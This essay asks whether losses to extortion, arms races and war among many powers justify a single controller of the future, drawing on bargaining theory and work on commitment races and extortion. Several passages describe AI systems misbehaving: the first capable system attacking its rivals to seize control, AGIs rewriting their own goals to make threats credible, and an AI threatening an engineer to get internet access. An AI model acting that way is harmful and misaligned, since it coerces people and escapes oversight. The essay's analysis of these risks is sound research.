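# Does the value lost to threats and conflict justify a single controller of the future?

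## The argument and the terms it uses

Philosophers and AI researchers who think about the long-term future disagree about how many actors should hold power in it. In one kind of future, a single authority holds power that nobody can challenge. In another, several powers share control, such as states, companies, AI systems or something that does not exist yet. Sharing power lets many different values shape what happens, but it also leaves the powers free to threaten, arm against and fight each other.

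One argument holds that the damage from threats and fighting could outweigh everything that sharing power brings. In outline:

1. If many powerful actors with different values share the future, they will lose some of its value to extortion, arms races and war.
2. A single controller would avoid most of these losses, because it would have no rivals.
3. The value saved in this way may exceed the value lost because one controller's values are narrower than those of many actors together.

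If all of this holds, a future under one controller may be better in expectation, meaning on average across possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. Almost everyone would agree that rivals lose something to conflict. The disagreement is about amounts, and until someone compares them, the argument shows only that a single controller could be better. Several of its terms need defining before that comparison, especially "single controller".

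### Singletons and single controllers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2006), defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, and one universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect each other.

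The definition leaves open whose values the agency serves. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom would count all advanced cultures together as one agency if they came to accept the same fundamental values. He would also count a world that had adopted a moral code whose followers give preferential treatment to each other, since holdouts would then have a selfish reason to join. He writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain as many people with clashing goals as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

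A single controller is a singleton whose decisions follow one actor's values. A dictator who has disarmed every rival is an example. A world parliament with a monopoly on force is a singleton but not a single controller.

This difference creates a difficulty for the argument. Ending arms races requires an authority with the power to end them, and a world parliament with that power would do as well as a dictator, without the drawback of narrow values. So anyone who makes the argument has to explain why a singleton that serves many values is not an available option.

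The most plausible explanation concerns how singletons come about. Bostrom describes a gradual route, in which support for central authority grows as coordination problems become more pressing, perhaps after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. In another route, one agency gains a decisive technological lead, for example in AI, and uses it to stop the others from catching up. The gradual route needs the consent of many parties who may distrust each other, whereas a decisive lead needs no consent and tends to leave one actor in charge. Somebody who expects the gradual route to fail could therefore think that the only options are a single controller and no singleton at all. This is a claim about politics and technology that the three premises don't include.

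Bostrom lists reasons on both sides. A singleton could prevent a wasteful race to settle space, as well as arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows. But when one state among many goes bad, the others limit the damage: they may overtake it, accept its emigrants, pass on their technology or serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton would have no other states to check it, and new surveillance and security technology might make it permanently stable. He also warns that trying to impose a singleton on powerful opponents by force could be costly and risky.

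### Multipolar futures

In a multipolar future, several actors hold enough power that none can impose its will on the rest. Today's world, with nine nuclear-armed states, is a modest example.

Much of the recent writing on polarity is about AI. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent AI system or several will shape the future, and which would be safer for humanity. They suppose that each new system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single superintelligence is in charge, humanity has only that one chance. If there are many, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and humanity may also be able to form coalitions with some of the others. They tentatively prefer the multipolar outcome.

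Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who defend multipolar futures, accept that a high enough chance of persistent conflict among superintelligences could make gambling on a single superintelligence safer, because humans could die as bystanders however many of the systems are friendly. They don't estimate that chance, so their defense leaves open the question on which the argument for a single controller depends.

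Most of the draft is about which outcome is more likely. In its simplest model, the first capable system attacks its potential rivals as soon as it can, and a rival survives only if its defenses are ready in time. One system ends up in control whenever the time needed to attack is shorter than the rival's lag behind the first system plus the time the rival needs to defend itself. In a worked example, the lag is probably a matter of months while attack and defense take days, and the chance of a single winner is 92 percent or more. Those inputs are illustrations, not forecasts. Still, the model suggests that people may not get to choose between the two futures on their merits.

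### Measuring the value of a future

The argument compares futures by the fraction of attainable value each one realizes. Attainable value is the value the future would have if all reachable resources went to their best use. It is set equal to 1, so a future that realizes a quarter of it scores 0.25.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use a very similar scale in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organization Forethought. Their 1 is a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and their 0 is human extinction with no worthwhile successor. A future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. Some futures would be worse than extinction and score below zero. Moorhouse, answering readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread With Fin Moorhouse*, cautioned that it would be a mistake to picture even a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one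 as barren or hollow.

How a given future scores depends heavily on whether the values doing the scoring are linear or bounded.

Under linear values, each additional unit of resources is worth as much as the last. For example, two galaxies full of happy people would be exactly twice as good as one. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could ever affect about 20 billion galaxies, so under linear values an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the value of one that filled them all.

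Someone has bounded values if they think there is a limit to how good things can get, and that further resources add less and less. For example, they might think that a happy, free and peaceful solar system is already nearly as good as a future can be.

Linear and bounded values can favor different options in a choice that the two essayists describe. The first option is a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. The second is a guaranteed utopia of a hundred billion flourishing people, confined to the solar system. Linear values overwhelmingly favor the gamble, because its expected value is a hundred-thousandth of that of a near-best future, while the utopia's is only one 20-billionth. Bounded values with a low enough limit favor the utopia, as most people presumably would.

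The same gap determines how much value is lost in a war. Suppose a conflict destroys half of all reachable resources and does no other harm. On linear values, half of attainable value is lost, but on bounded values with a low limit, the remaining resources may be more than enough to reach that limit, in which case almost nothing is lost.

Whether values are linear or bounded also changes the verdict on the ten percent case. Assume that the friendly superintelligences end up with a tenth of all resources, and that what the others do with the rest is neither good nor bad. On linear values, a guaranteed tenth of the resources scores 0.1, and so does a one-in-ten chance that a single friendly superintelligence gets all of them. The two futures tie, so any loss to conflict favors the single superintelligence and any gain from trade favors the multipolar future. On bounded values, a tenth of the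 universe may already be worth close to the maximum, in which case the multipolar future is much better unless conflict ruins nearly everything. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't make this calculation, since their concern is human survival, but it shows why the argument for a single controller looks much stronger to people with linear values.

Bounded values offer less protection than this suggests, however. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilizations, humanity's contribution is a tiny step along the curve. A curve is nearly straight over a tiny step, so these values behave like linear ones in practice. Other bounded views add up good and bad things separately, and on those views a small amount of deliberate harm can cancel a great deal of good.

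### Who raises the problem

Few of the writers whose work supports parts of the argument endorse its conclusion. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) puts most of its hope for a very good future in trade among groups with different values, and it counts concentration of power as an obstacle to that future. It also warns that even a small risk of groups carrying out threats against each other could eliminate much of the expected value of such a world. The essay acknowledges that it has not examined threats in depth, and it does not estimate the size of the danger.

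Bostrom comes to central authority from another direction, the spread of destructive technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), proposes that the urn contains at least one. Stated more exactly, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

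- States have too little capacity for preventive policing to stop individuals and small groups reliably from doing highly illegal things.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

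Some black balls would let individuals cause mass destruction. Bostrom's example is a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Other black balls would do harm through many small actions that add up, as in a far more severe version of global warming, or through an accident nobody foresaw.

Bostrom's "safe first strike" case is the closest to the argument for a single controller. Suppose that nuclear missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived more or less intact, or believed it would, and the other side would have been destroyed. Each side would then have had reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to. Better domestic policing would not help, because the states themselves are the danger. Bostrom thinks effective global governance would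 make the solution simple, since the global authority could ban the weapons and inspect everyone, or keep the only arsenal itself. He notes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would in theory be sufficient.

Bostrom cites the actual Cold War as a reason not to wait until such a danger appears before dealing with it. Both sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, and getting rid of most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

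The hypothesis supports the argument less directly than it seems to. Its threshold for "devastation" is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Either would be worse than anything in modern history, but civilization might recover, and on linear values a recovered civilization could still achieve nearly everything. To put most of attainable value at stake, the argument needs the stronger version that Bostrom mentions and sets aside, in which the default result is extinction or a permanent blight on humanity's prospects. The hypothesis also requires only a limited authority, which must be able to stop a first strike but need not decide what people do with the galaxies, so a singleton with many values inside it would be enough.

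Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He calls it a pro tanto reason for stronger global governance, meaning that it has some weight but other reasons may outweigh it. One opposing reason he names is the danger of a single point of failure if a harmful ideology captures a world government.

### What the comparison needs

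Narrow rule reduces value breadth, the number of different sets of values that have power over how resources are used. This loss is weighed against conflict losses, the value lost to arms spending, racing, war and executed threats. Extortion means threatening harm that the threatener would not otherwise want to do, in order to gain a concession. An executed threat is one that the threatener carries out because the target did not give in. Executed threats need separate treatment because they don't just waste resources, as an unused weapon does, but use them for a purpose that the victim regards as terrible, which can push the value of a future below zero.

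To weigh the two futures, someone would have to estimate four quantities, each as a share of attainable value:

- what a single controller would achieve, averaged over the actors who might plausibly gain that position
- what a multipolar future would achieve if its members traded and never threatened or fought each other
- how much of that the members would lose to conflict
- how much a single controller would lose to conflict anyway, including the struggle to reach its position

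All four can change depending on whether values are linear or bounded, so comparing the same two futures can lead to opposite verdicts. The break-even point is the level of conflict losses at which the two futures have equal expected value.

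## Why parties who would both lose by fighting still fight

The argument for a single controller assumes that rivals who share the future will sometimes fight each other. That needs explaining, because war wastes resources that the rivals could have divided between them. In the influential political science article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war. Both sides know they will lose something by fighting, so why don't they agree beforehand on a settlement that reflects who would probably win, and avoid those losses?

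### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both claim a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and the fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 50 to A (60 percent of 100, minus 10) and 30 to B (40 percent of 100, minus 10). A gains from any settlement that gives it more than 50, and B gains from any that gives it more than 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. So every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than war.

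Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of victory and cA and cB are the two sides' costs of fighting, as fractions of the prize, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is the total cost of the war, so a costlier war leaves more settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

The result depends on three assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory that both sides could in principle agree on. It must be possible to divide the prize, or to make up for an uneven division with money or other concessions. Neither side can like gambling for its own sake, so each must value a certain half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all of it. Actors with linear values value the two equally, while actors with bounded values prefer the certain half, which widens the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

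Fearon used the bargaining range to criticize the common view that wars happen because no world government exists to prevent them. The lack of a world government explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose to when both would do better by settling. The same objection applies to the argument for a single controller. The fact that nobody rules over rivals isn't enough to show that they would lose a great deal to war. Something specific also has to stop them from reaching a settlement or keeping to it.

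Fearon also assumes that whoever decides to fight bears the costs, which is often false. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, models a state with two factions, where winning a war improves the ruling faction's chances of staying in power. That faction may choose war even though the state as a whole would do better by settling.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

Sometimes the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A believes it has an 80 percent chance, B believes it has a 60 percent chance, and fighting would cost each side 10 percent of the prize. A will refuse any share below 70 percent and B any share below 50. Those demands add up to 120 percent, so no split can satisfy both. Fearon argues that perfectly rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, so their disagreement must come from private information, such as secret weapons and plans.

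War can also happen when the sides agree on the odds but one is unsure how much the other minds fighting. Suppose A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand and doesn't know whether war would cost B 10 or 30. B would let A have up to 70 if the cost is 10 and up to 90 if it is 30. If A thinks the higher cost is 60 percent likely, it can safely demand 70. But demanding 90 brings A an average of 74, from a 60 percent chance of getting 90 and a 40 percent chance of a war worth 50 to A. A therefore does better by demanding 90, despite the risk of war.

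A can't find out whether B would fight by asking, because B gains by claiming to be ready whether or not it is. To be believed, B has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilizing troops, which can itself bring war closer. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight. Three days earlier their foreign secretary, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

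Japan faced a related difficulty in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses, and it knew how much its own army had improved. If the Russians had known this, they might have offered better terms. But they had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

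Powell argues that hidden information cannot explain every war. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know each other's strength and determination well. He also points to Britain, whose leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims for years and went to war in 1939 once they were fairly confident that they faced an opponent they were unwilling to satisfy. If uncertainty had been the only cause, learning more should have made a settlement easier.

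### Promises that nobody can enforce

Rivals with no secrets from each other may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can rely on the other's promise of peace.

States are in this position if striking first greatly improves their odds. Suppose the prize is still 100 and war still costs each side 10, but A wins 75 percent of the time if it attacks first and 45 percent if B does. A can expect 65 from attacking, so it will refuse to settle for less. B can expect 45 from attacking, which leaves at most 55 for A. The bargaining range is empty, as it is whenever the advantage of going first (here 30 points) exceeds the combined cost of war (here 20). Bostrom's "safe first strike"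 is an extreme case. Fearon doubts that the advantage often causes war by itself. In 1914 European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the range, which makes bluffs and misjudgments more dangerous.

A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose A and B will divide 100 every year for a very long time. A war would permanently destroy 20 percent of the yearly prize, and the winner would take the remaining 80 each year. A's chance of winning will rise from 30 percent this year to 70 percent next year.

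- If B attacks now, it can expect 56 a year on average (70 percent of 80).
- If B waits, A will be able to insist on 56 a year, which leaves B with 44. B might take the whole 100 this year, but one good year hardly matters over a long future.

So B attacks. Both sides would do better if A accepted 35 a year forever, because A would get more than the 24 it can expect from a war now, and B would get 65. But nothing will hold A to 35 once it can demand 56. Fearon points out that a declining side can choose preventive war without fearing an attack, because it fears the terms of the peace it will later have to accept.

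Powell's condition for a preventive war between patient rivals is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of victory and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent of the prize, one side's chance of victory must rise by more than 25 percentage points to meet this condition. A's rise from 30 to 70 percent is large enough, but a rise to only 50 percent would not have led to war.

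Though Powell doesn't point it out, his inequality can't hold if war would destroy half of the prize or more, because a chance of victory can't rise by more than 100 percentage points. His condition for war over a first-strike advantage has the same limit. In these models, then, fully informed rivals never start a war that they expect to destroy half or more of what they are fighting over. They could still lose more than half through several wars in succession, and the limit doesn't apply to wars that start from bluffing or miscalculation.

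Some concessions themselves shift power to the side that receives them. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and a costly war followed.

War over a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne or a holy site, comes down to another promise that nobody can enforce. Fearon thought such prizes were rarely a separate cause of war, because rivals can offer payments, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for example, have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Powell adds that a lottery needs enforcement. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over a holy site and B has a 40 percent chance, both would prefer a lottery with the same odds, because it avoids the costs of fighting.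 But the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something compels it to.

Peace can also be expensive enough to cause war. If one side has to pay for deterrence forever, it may prefer a war that could end the expense. Powell cites a 1953 letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union would drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, the country would have to consider starting a war at the most favorable moment.

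These causes can't be used to estimate how often war would happen, so any figure for conflict losses has to come from elsewhere. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. The theory is also weak on how wars end. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that it doesn't specify how fighting could remove a commitment problem, short of wiping out one side.

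### Commitments made too early

Binding promises would prevent many of these wars, but binding commitments can also cause wars. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

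In the earlier example of a prize of 100, suppose two flexible sides settle in the middle of the bargaining range, at 60 for A and 40 for B. Either side can instead commit in advance to demanding 8 more than this share and to fighting if refused. A flexible opponent gives way, because what remains is still slightly better than war. If both sides commit, their demands add up to 116, and they fight.

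| | B stays flexible | B commits to taking 48 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 52, B gets 48 |
| **A commits to taking 68** | A gets 68, B gets 32 | War: A gets 50, B gets 30 |

Committing against a flexible opponent gains 8. Committing against an opponent who has also committed loses only 2, compared with giving way. So each side does best to commit if it thinks the other is less than 80 percent likely to have committed. If each puts that chance at 50 percent, both commit and they fight, even though neither has hidden its strength or misunderstood the game. Both would be more careful if fighting left them with nothing and the demands stayed the same. A would then commit only if it put the chance below about 13 percent, and B only below 20 percent.

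Even parties that aren't greedy can end up fighting. Suppose A and B are dividing 100. A sincerely believes its fair share is 64, B sincerely believes its fair share is 40, and both have committed to punishing anyone who offers less. They will fight over a difference of 4. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that alter themselves early on to resist and punish bullying, but use different mathematical definitions of a fair division to decide what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

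Kokotajlo considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to any commitment it has learned about if resisting would be worse for it. It therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other agent has done, and by letting the other agent find out about its commitment. This gives even intelligent agents a reason to commit before thinking the matter through, although they would benefit collectively from more reflection.

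One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could commit itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its code, and that concern for reputation may restrain it less. He makes these claims tentatively and doesn't say that disaster is the default outcome.

### Would very capable AI agents avoid war?

Better reasoning would prevent some wars. A rational government that meets unexpected resistance should conclude that its opponent may be stronger than it thought. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way about their chances of winning, and he suspected that limits on human reasoning may explain more misjudgments of strength than military secrets do. AI agents might make fewer such mistakes. But Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that loyal and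 competent agents could still fight on behalf of owners whose interests clash. They classify this as conflict, as distinct from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together.

The optimistic case is that AI agents, unlike states, could prove what they know and bind themselves to agreements. Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, sets out this case and its weaknesses in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series written with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni. AGIs, or artificial general intelligences, are AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level.

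One reason is hidden information. An AI agent could prove its strength by letting a rival inspect a copy of it. If such proof is possible, the strongest agents have a reason to provide it. Anyone who stays silent then looks weaker, which gives the next strongest a reason to provide proof too, and so on. This can break down when the proof would expose a weakness, as it would have for Japan in 1904. Clifton proposes conditional disclosure, which could work in two ways. The agents could send copies to inspect each other and report back only what a bargain requires. Or one agent could reveal its military secrets only after the other had committed not to exploit them, and they could then replace the war with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would. Clifton cites a result, from work with DiGiovanni, that agents who can disclose and commit in this way always have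 a stable outcome available that wastes nothing.

The same abilities would deal with broken promises. Two agents could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, then hand power to it. A rising power could then bind itself to moderate demands, and the loser of a lottery could not go back on the result.

Clifton gives three reasons why this might not work:

- In the early stages, building a more transparent successor may take time, and an agent that spends the time may fall behind its rivals.
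- AI systems may become able to start destructive wars before they are able to inspect each other or design trustworthy successors.
- Even very advanced civilizations may be too complex to verify. The only way to learn how willing a civilization is to fight may be to run expensive simulations of it.

The early obstacles would fade as the agents improved, so they are a reason for a permanent single controller only if early wars could do permanent damage, for example by destroying civilization or by fixing who rules afterward. Limits on verification could last forever, but nobody has shown how much war they would cause.

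Partial progress could even increase total losses, because agents that became somewhat better at making believable commitments might threaten each other more often. The research directions that Hammond and colleagues list include letting agents simulate and inspect each other, which could make commitments more believable, but also limiting agents' power to commit.

Transparency and enforceable treaties don't remove the danger of committing too early, because an agent may have to commit before it knows what others have committed to. As a partial remedy, Clifton suggests that agents also agree on what happens if their demands clash. They could commit to a second round of bargaining, then to a third if the second fails. This is one of a group of proposals called safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain in ways that leave every party at least as well off.

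Some people expect superintelligent systems to avoid such conflicts on their own. The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposed that an agent could escape a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and then claimed only that the method might keep a small clash of demands from turning into a disaster.

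The argument so far assumes that the agents dislike fighting. Clifton considers it unlikely that an agent would find war costless, but a desire to harm rivals shrinks the bargaining range even when war remains costly. If A and B each value a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain to themselves, the range for A's share in the original example shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. If they value the two equally, the range disappears. Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers select agents that score best relative to others, an agent can benefit by giving up some of its own score to lower everyone else's.

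An agent might also deliberately change its own preferences. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that if others can partly observe what an AGI wants, it may have reason to rewrite its goals so that it can promise, bargain and threaten more effectively. Such a change could help keep the peace by making the agent's promises believable. But an agent that came to want to punish anyone who refused its terms would also make more convincing threats, and two rivals that had both changed in this way would find it harder to settle.

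## How extortion destroys value

Rivals can lose value to each other without fighting a war. If one gives in to extortion, it loses control of resources to the other. If it refuses, the other may carry out the threat, leaving both worse off.

### How extortion differs from trade and deterrence

Tobias Baumann notes in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Factors of extortion scenarios* that extortion has the same basic payoffs as trade. One party pays, and both parties do better than they would have without a deal. A shopkeeper would rather pay a gang than have his windows smashed, just as a customer would rather pay a baker than go without bread.

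Trade leaves a person better off than if the other party didn't exist, while extortion leaves them worse off. A customer would have no bread without the baker, but a shopkeeper would have both his windows and his money without the gang that threatens to break the windows unless he pays. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same comparison in the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*. In their example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

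Baumann compares extortion with a default, such as what the threatener would have done if she were just pursuing her own interests. He concedes that the default can be hard to define. Some countries punish people who fail to help in an emergency. A complete egoist would by default walk past, so threatening him with punishment technically counts as extortion. Most people support such laws anyway, because the average person gains from living under them.

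Deterrence also relies on a threat, which takes effect only if the target does something harmful first. A state that promises to retaliate against an invasion asks only that its neighbor stay out. The test of removing the other party can give the wrong answer here. A neighbor that wants the state's land would be better off if the state had never existed, but that doesn't make the neighbor a victim of extortion. Distinguishing deterrence from extortion therefore also requires asking whether the threatener demands anything beyond leaving others alone. The distinction is a poor guide to how much harm follows if deterrence fails, and Baumann considers retaliatory threats about as worrying as extortion.

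### One threat, step by step

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, also by Baumann, gives an example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She demands $1,000 for not pressing it.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
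|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

If Bob is sure that Alice will press the button, he should pay. But once he has refused, pressing it costs Alice $500 and brings her nothing. If she cares only about the consequences from that moment on, she won't press it. Bob knows this, so he refuses, and Alice has no reason to make the threat.

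So the threat works only if Alice has some reason to press the button after a refusal. One possible reason is reputation. If she plans to threaten other people, pressing the button shows them that she carries out her threats, and a single later victim who pays $1,000 because of what happened to Bob gives her twice what pressing it cost. Members of the mafia may gain respect by carrying out threats. Baumann still expects that in most settings a reputation for making threats hurts the threatener more than it helps, because other people become less willing to deal with her.

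Alice could also remove her own choice in advance, like an army that burns the bridge behind it so it can't retreat. Economists have studied such tactics at least since Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which examined both open and tacit bargaining. Or she could change what she wants. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the Forethought essay, MacAskill warns that future groups could modify themselves, or make binding commitments, so that they would produce things others regard as bad unless those others pay.

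Paying costs Bob $1,000, and he loses $10,000 if Alice carries out the threat, so he does better to pay whenever he thinks she is more than 10 percent likely to press the button. Because the harm is so much larger than the payment, the threat can work even if Bob doubts that Alice would carry it out.

Alice doesn't need to be certain that Bob will pay, either. If she has bound herself to carry out the threat, she gains $1,000 when he pays and loses $500 when he refuses, so she profits on average if he is more than one-third likely to pay. Suppose she threatens ten people like Bob, and four of them pay. She collects $4,000 and spends $3,000 pressing the button six times, so she makes $1,000, while her victims lose $64,000. Extortion can therefore be profitable even if the extorter carries out most of her threats, as long as doing so costs her little.

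### How much a threat is worth

Baumann's Alice asks for $1,000, but she could probably get more. The mathematician John Nash worked out how much two bargainers should expect to get, at first assuming that neither could choose what would happen if they failed to agree. He set out four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, including that the bargainers waste nothing and that bargainers in identical positions get identical results (Kuhn, Harsanyi et al., 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). The only solution that meets all four maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal.

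Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to bargainers who choose their threats. Each side first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and then they bargain with these threats as the fallback. A good threat in this model can leave the threatener badly off, as long as it leaves the other side much worse off.

Suppose the two sides are dividing a total of S in money that they value linearly, and that the first would be left with a and the second with b if both carried out their threats. The first then gets (S + a − b)/2 and the second gets the rest. In the example, S is $20,000, a is $9,500 and b is zero, so Alice ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250. She has taken $4,750 from him, nearly half of what he had, without pressing the button. In general, a threat is worth half the difference between the harm it does to the target and its cost to the threatener.

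Nobody carries out a threat in this model, because both sides know everything that matters and always reach a deal. The model explains why being able to hurt others is an advantage and who gets a worse deal as a result, but it can't explain why any harm would occur. It also assumes that threats are irrevocable, which is false for the Alice who looks only at consequences. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two sides deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts than when they meet only once.

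### What makes extortion more or less likely

Baumann suggests three rough conditions, and he thinks extortion works well only if all of them hold.

| Condition | In the example | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener can gain more than she can lose | Alice can gain $1,000 or lose $500 | The button costs Alice $5,000 |
| Giving in costs the target less than the further loss if the threat is executed | Paying costs Bob $1,000, and execution costs him $9,000 more | Alice demands $9,000 |
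| Execution hurts the target more than the threatener | Bob loses $10,000 and Alice loses $500 | The button also destroys all of Alice's money |

If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, a binding threat would be worth making only if she thought Bob was more than 83 percent likely to pay. If she demanded $9,000, Bob should refuse unless he was more than 90 percent sure she would press the button.

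Retaliation affects the first and third conditions. Suppose Bob also has a button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to use it if she uses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500, so making it is worthwhile for her only if Bob is more than 71 percent likely to pay. Baumann thinks this is why neither superpower demanded money from the other during the Cold War by threatening to use a nuclear bomb. Either could have done enormous harm, but it would have had too much to lose by carrying out the threat.

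Giving in also shows others that threats work. If paying Alice would bring three more people with the same demand, and Bob would pay them too, giving in would cost him $4,000, so he should refuse unless he thinks she is more than 40 percent likely to press the button. Similarly, if terrorists demand a million dollars for a captured journalist, a government may value her life at far more than that and still do better by refusing. Baumann reports that the major Western powers promised not to pay such ransoms, but that only the United States and Britain kept the promise.

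Third parties may also punish the threatener, and they are more likely to do so if the threat targets something they care about. A threat against rare values therefore gives most people little reason to step in. This is a particular problem for multipolar futures, because a wider range of values means more values that few others share. But people can disapprove of extortion as a practice without sharing the victim's values, and such disapproval protects unusual values as well.

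Better prediction could help either the threatener or the target. Baumann considers two agents that can read each other's source code. The target might never give in, in which case the threatener foresees this and makes no threat. It seems just as plausible that the threatener commits first and the target sees the commitment and gives in. The outcome depends on who commits first, as in a commitment race. Being the better predictor may even be a disadvantage, because it makes the other side's commitments visible and therefore effective.

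Some threats are hard to make believable. Baumann imagines an AI system that tells an engineer that unless he connects it to the internet now, it will kill him after it takes over the world. By then, it would gain nothing by killing him. Extortion is also harder if the target can hide what he values or pretend to comply.

### What extortion costs

When Bob pays Alice, the money still exists, so whether the future is worse depends on which of them would have used it better. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that extortion would tend to move resources away from people with the correct moral view, because they may be less willing to threaten others. Those people could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

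On linear values, losing resources to extorters would break the tie in the ten percent case, where a multipolar future and a single superintelligence both scored 0.1. If extorters took half of the friendly systems' resources and used them for things that are neither good nor bad, the multipolar future's score would fall to 0.05. On bounded values, the loss might hardly matter.

Making threats and guarding against them also uses up resources. By Nash's rule, Alice's button is worth up to $4,750 to her, and a shield that made it useless would be worth as much to Bob. If Alice paid $4,750 for the button without expecting a shield, and Bob then paid $4,750 for the shield, they would have spent $9,500 of their combined $20,000, and neither would have gained anything from the other. A future like this could look peaceful and still lose nearly half its resources.

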